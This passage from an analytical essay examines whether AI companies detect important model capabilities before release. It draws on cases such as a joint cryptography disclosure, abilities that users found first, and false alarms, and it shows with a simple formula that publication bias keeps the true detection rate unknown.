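However, Todd overestimated Mythos Preview's time horizon. Based on the model's AECI score, Todd expected about six hours at 80% reliability, roughly twice what METR measured. METR tested an early version, which may explain part of the difference.

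### Broken codes and no product

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint Statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on Recent Advances in Cryptography* that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

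The companies say that the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned. *UK Cyber Agency Confirms New Encryption Threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers the discovery new and valid and says it concerns algorithms in use. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had called for the same switch to be sped up on the most sensitive American networks.

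The models produced a result that experts could check without relying on a benchmark or a threshold, so there is little of the usual doubt about whether a score reflects a real ability. It is less clear how much time is left before others find such weaknesses. Two companies found them independently, so a third probably could too, and everyone else knows from the announcement that there is something to find.

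The lag between leading models and downloadable ones gives a rough idea of the time available. AISI and the security firm Irregular placed the hacking ability of one downloadable model, GLM 5.2, between that of two Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. If the lag in cryptography were similar, downloadable models would catch up four to seven months after the announcement, between April and July 2027. The companies plan to finish their own switch by the end of June, and many organisations will be slower. Catching up may well be harder in cryptography than in hacking, but the estimate suggests that even a warning before any product exists could leave little time.

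### Abilities that outsiders found first

GPT-3's step-by-step arithmetic and GPT-4o's success on school hacking exercises both came to light after customers already had the models. Neither case was unusual.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. The next day, TechCrunch's *The Latest Viral ChatGPT Trend Is Doing "Reverse Location Search" From Photos* (2025) reported that users were getting the model to work out where pictures had been taken, an obvious privacy risk that OpenAI's safety report on the model did not address. When TechCrunch tried the same photos on GPT-4o, the older model usually reached the same right answer. GPT-4o had been public since May 2024, so the warning came about eleven months after the capability reached the public, rather than one day. People didn't think of trying the task on the old model until they saw a new one do it.

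Another case is harder to classify because outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI missed an ability or found it and kept quiet. In September 2023, within days of the release of a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text instead of chatting, users discovered that it played decent chess if they gave it a game in standard notation. *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) estimated its strength at roughly 1,750 Elo, about the level of a good club player. OpenAI had not advertised this ability, but it later disclosed, in a paper on another subject, that GPT-4's training data included games by strong players. Staff may therefore have known about the chess ability and seen no reason to mention it.

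### Alarms that came to little

The clearest candidate for a false alarm is GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of this early language model because people might use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It released the model on 5 November, 264 days later, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The model could indeed write fluent text, but OpenAI had overestimated the harm that would follow.

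Smaller false alarms occur inside companies. In the first weeks that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally, its staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it would not have noticed contributions that staff undervalued.

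Some critics also consider the warning about Mythos Preview's hacking ability a false alarm. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, puts the chance that people exaggerated this ability at 50%. He points out that the benchmarks on which the model did less impressively don't measure the ability that worried people most, finding serious new flaws in important software. He adds that the model may have drawn attention to something that was already becoming true.

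Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks was well founded and came before general release, but its warning about finding software flaws seems to have come late. Opus 4.6, which was already on general sale, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios. The start-up AISLE also reports that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

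### Nobody counts the misses

Most of the early detections in the table are known because the company chose to publish them, so the table doesn't show that companies usually detect abilities months in advance. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It tested Mythos Preview in March, but the result did not become public until May.

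Suppose that companies detect a share $s$ of important abilities before release. They publish each detection with probability $a$, and outsiders discover and publicise each miss with probability $b$. The share of known cases that look like successful detections is

$$\frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)b}$$

If companies catch half of all abilities and publish 80% of those catches, and outsiders find 20% of the misses, the public record will show a success rate of 80%. If companies publish only 20% of their catches and outsiders find 80% of the misses, the record will show a success rate of 20% for the same testing. Nobody knows the share of catches that get published ($a$) or the share of misses that outsiders find ($b$), so we can't calculate the share of abilities that companies catch ($s$) from the public record, and adding more cases of the same kind wouldn't help.

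The direction of the bias probably depends on the ability. Companies have legal and reputational reasons to report a dangerous ability that they caught and have under control, but commercial reasons not to disclose an advance that would help competitors. A harmless skill such as chess may go unreported because nobody thought it worth mentioning.

The lead times are also biased, because they depend on when a company decides to sell. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale on 7 April, the same tests on the same days would have given 42 days' warning instead of 105. A company that detects an ability late but delays release for months will seem to have had more warning than one that detects it early and releases the model the following week.
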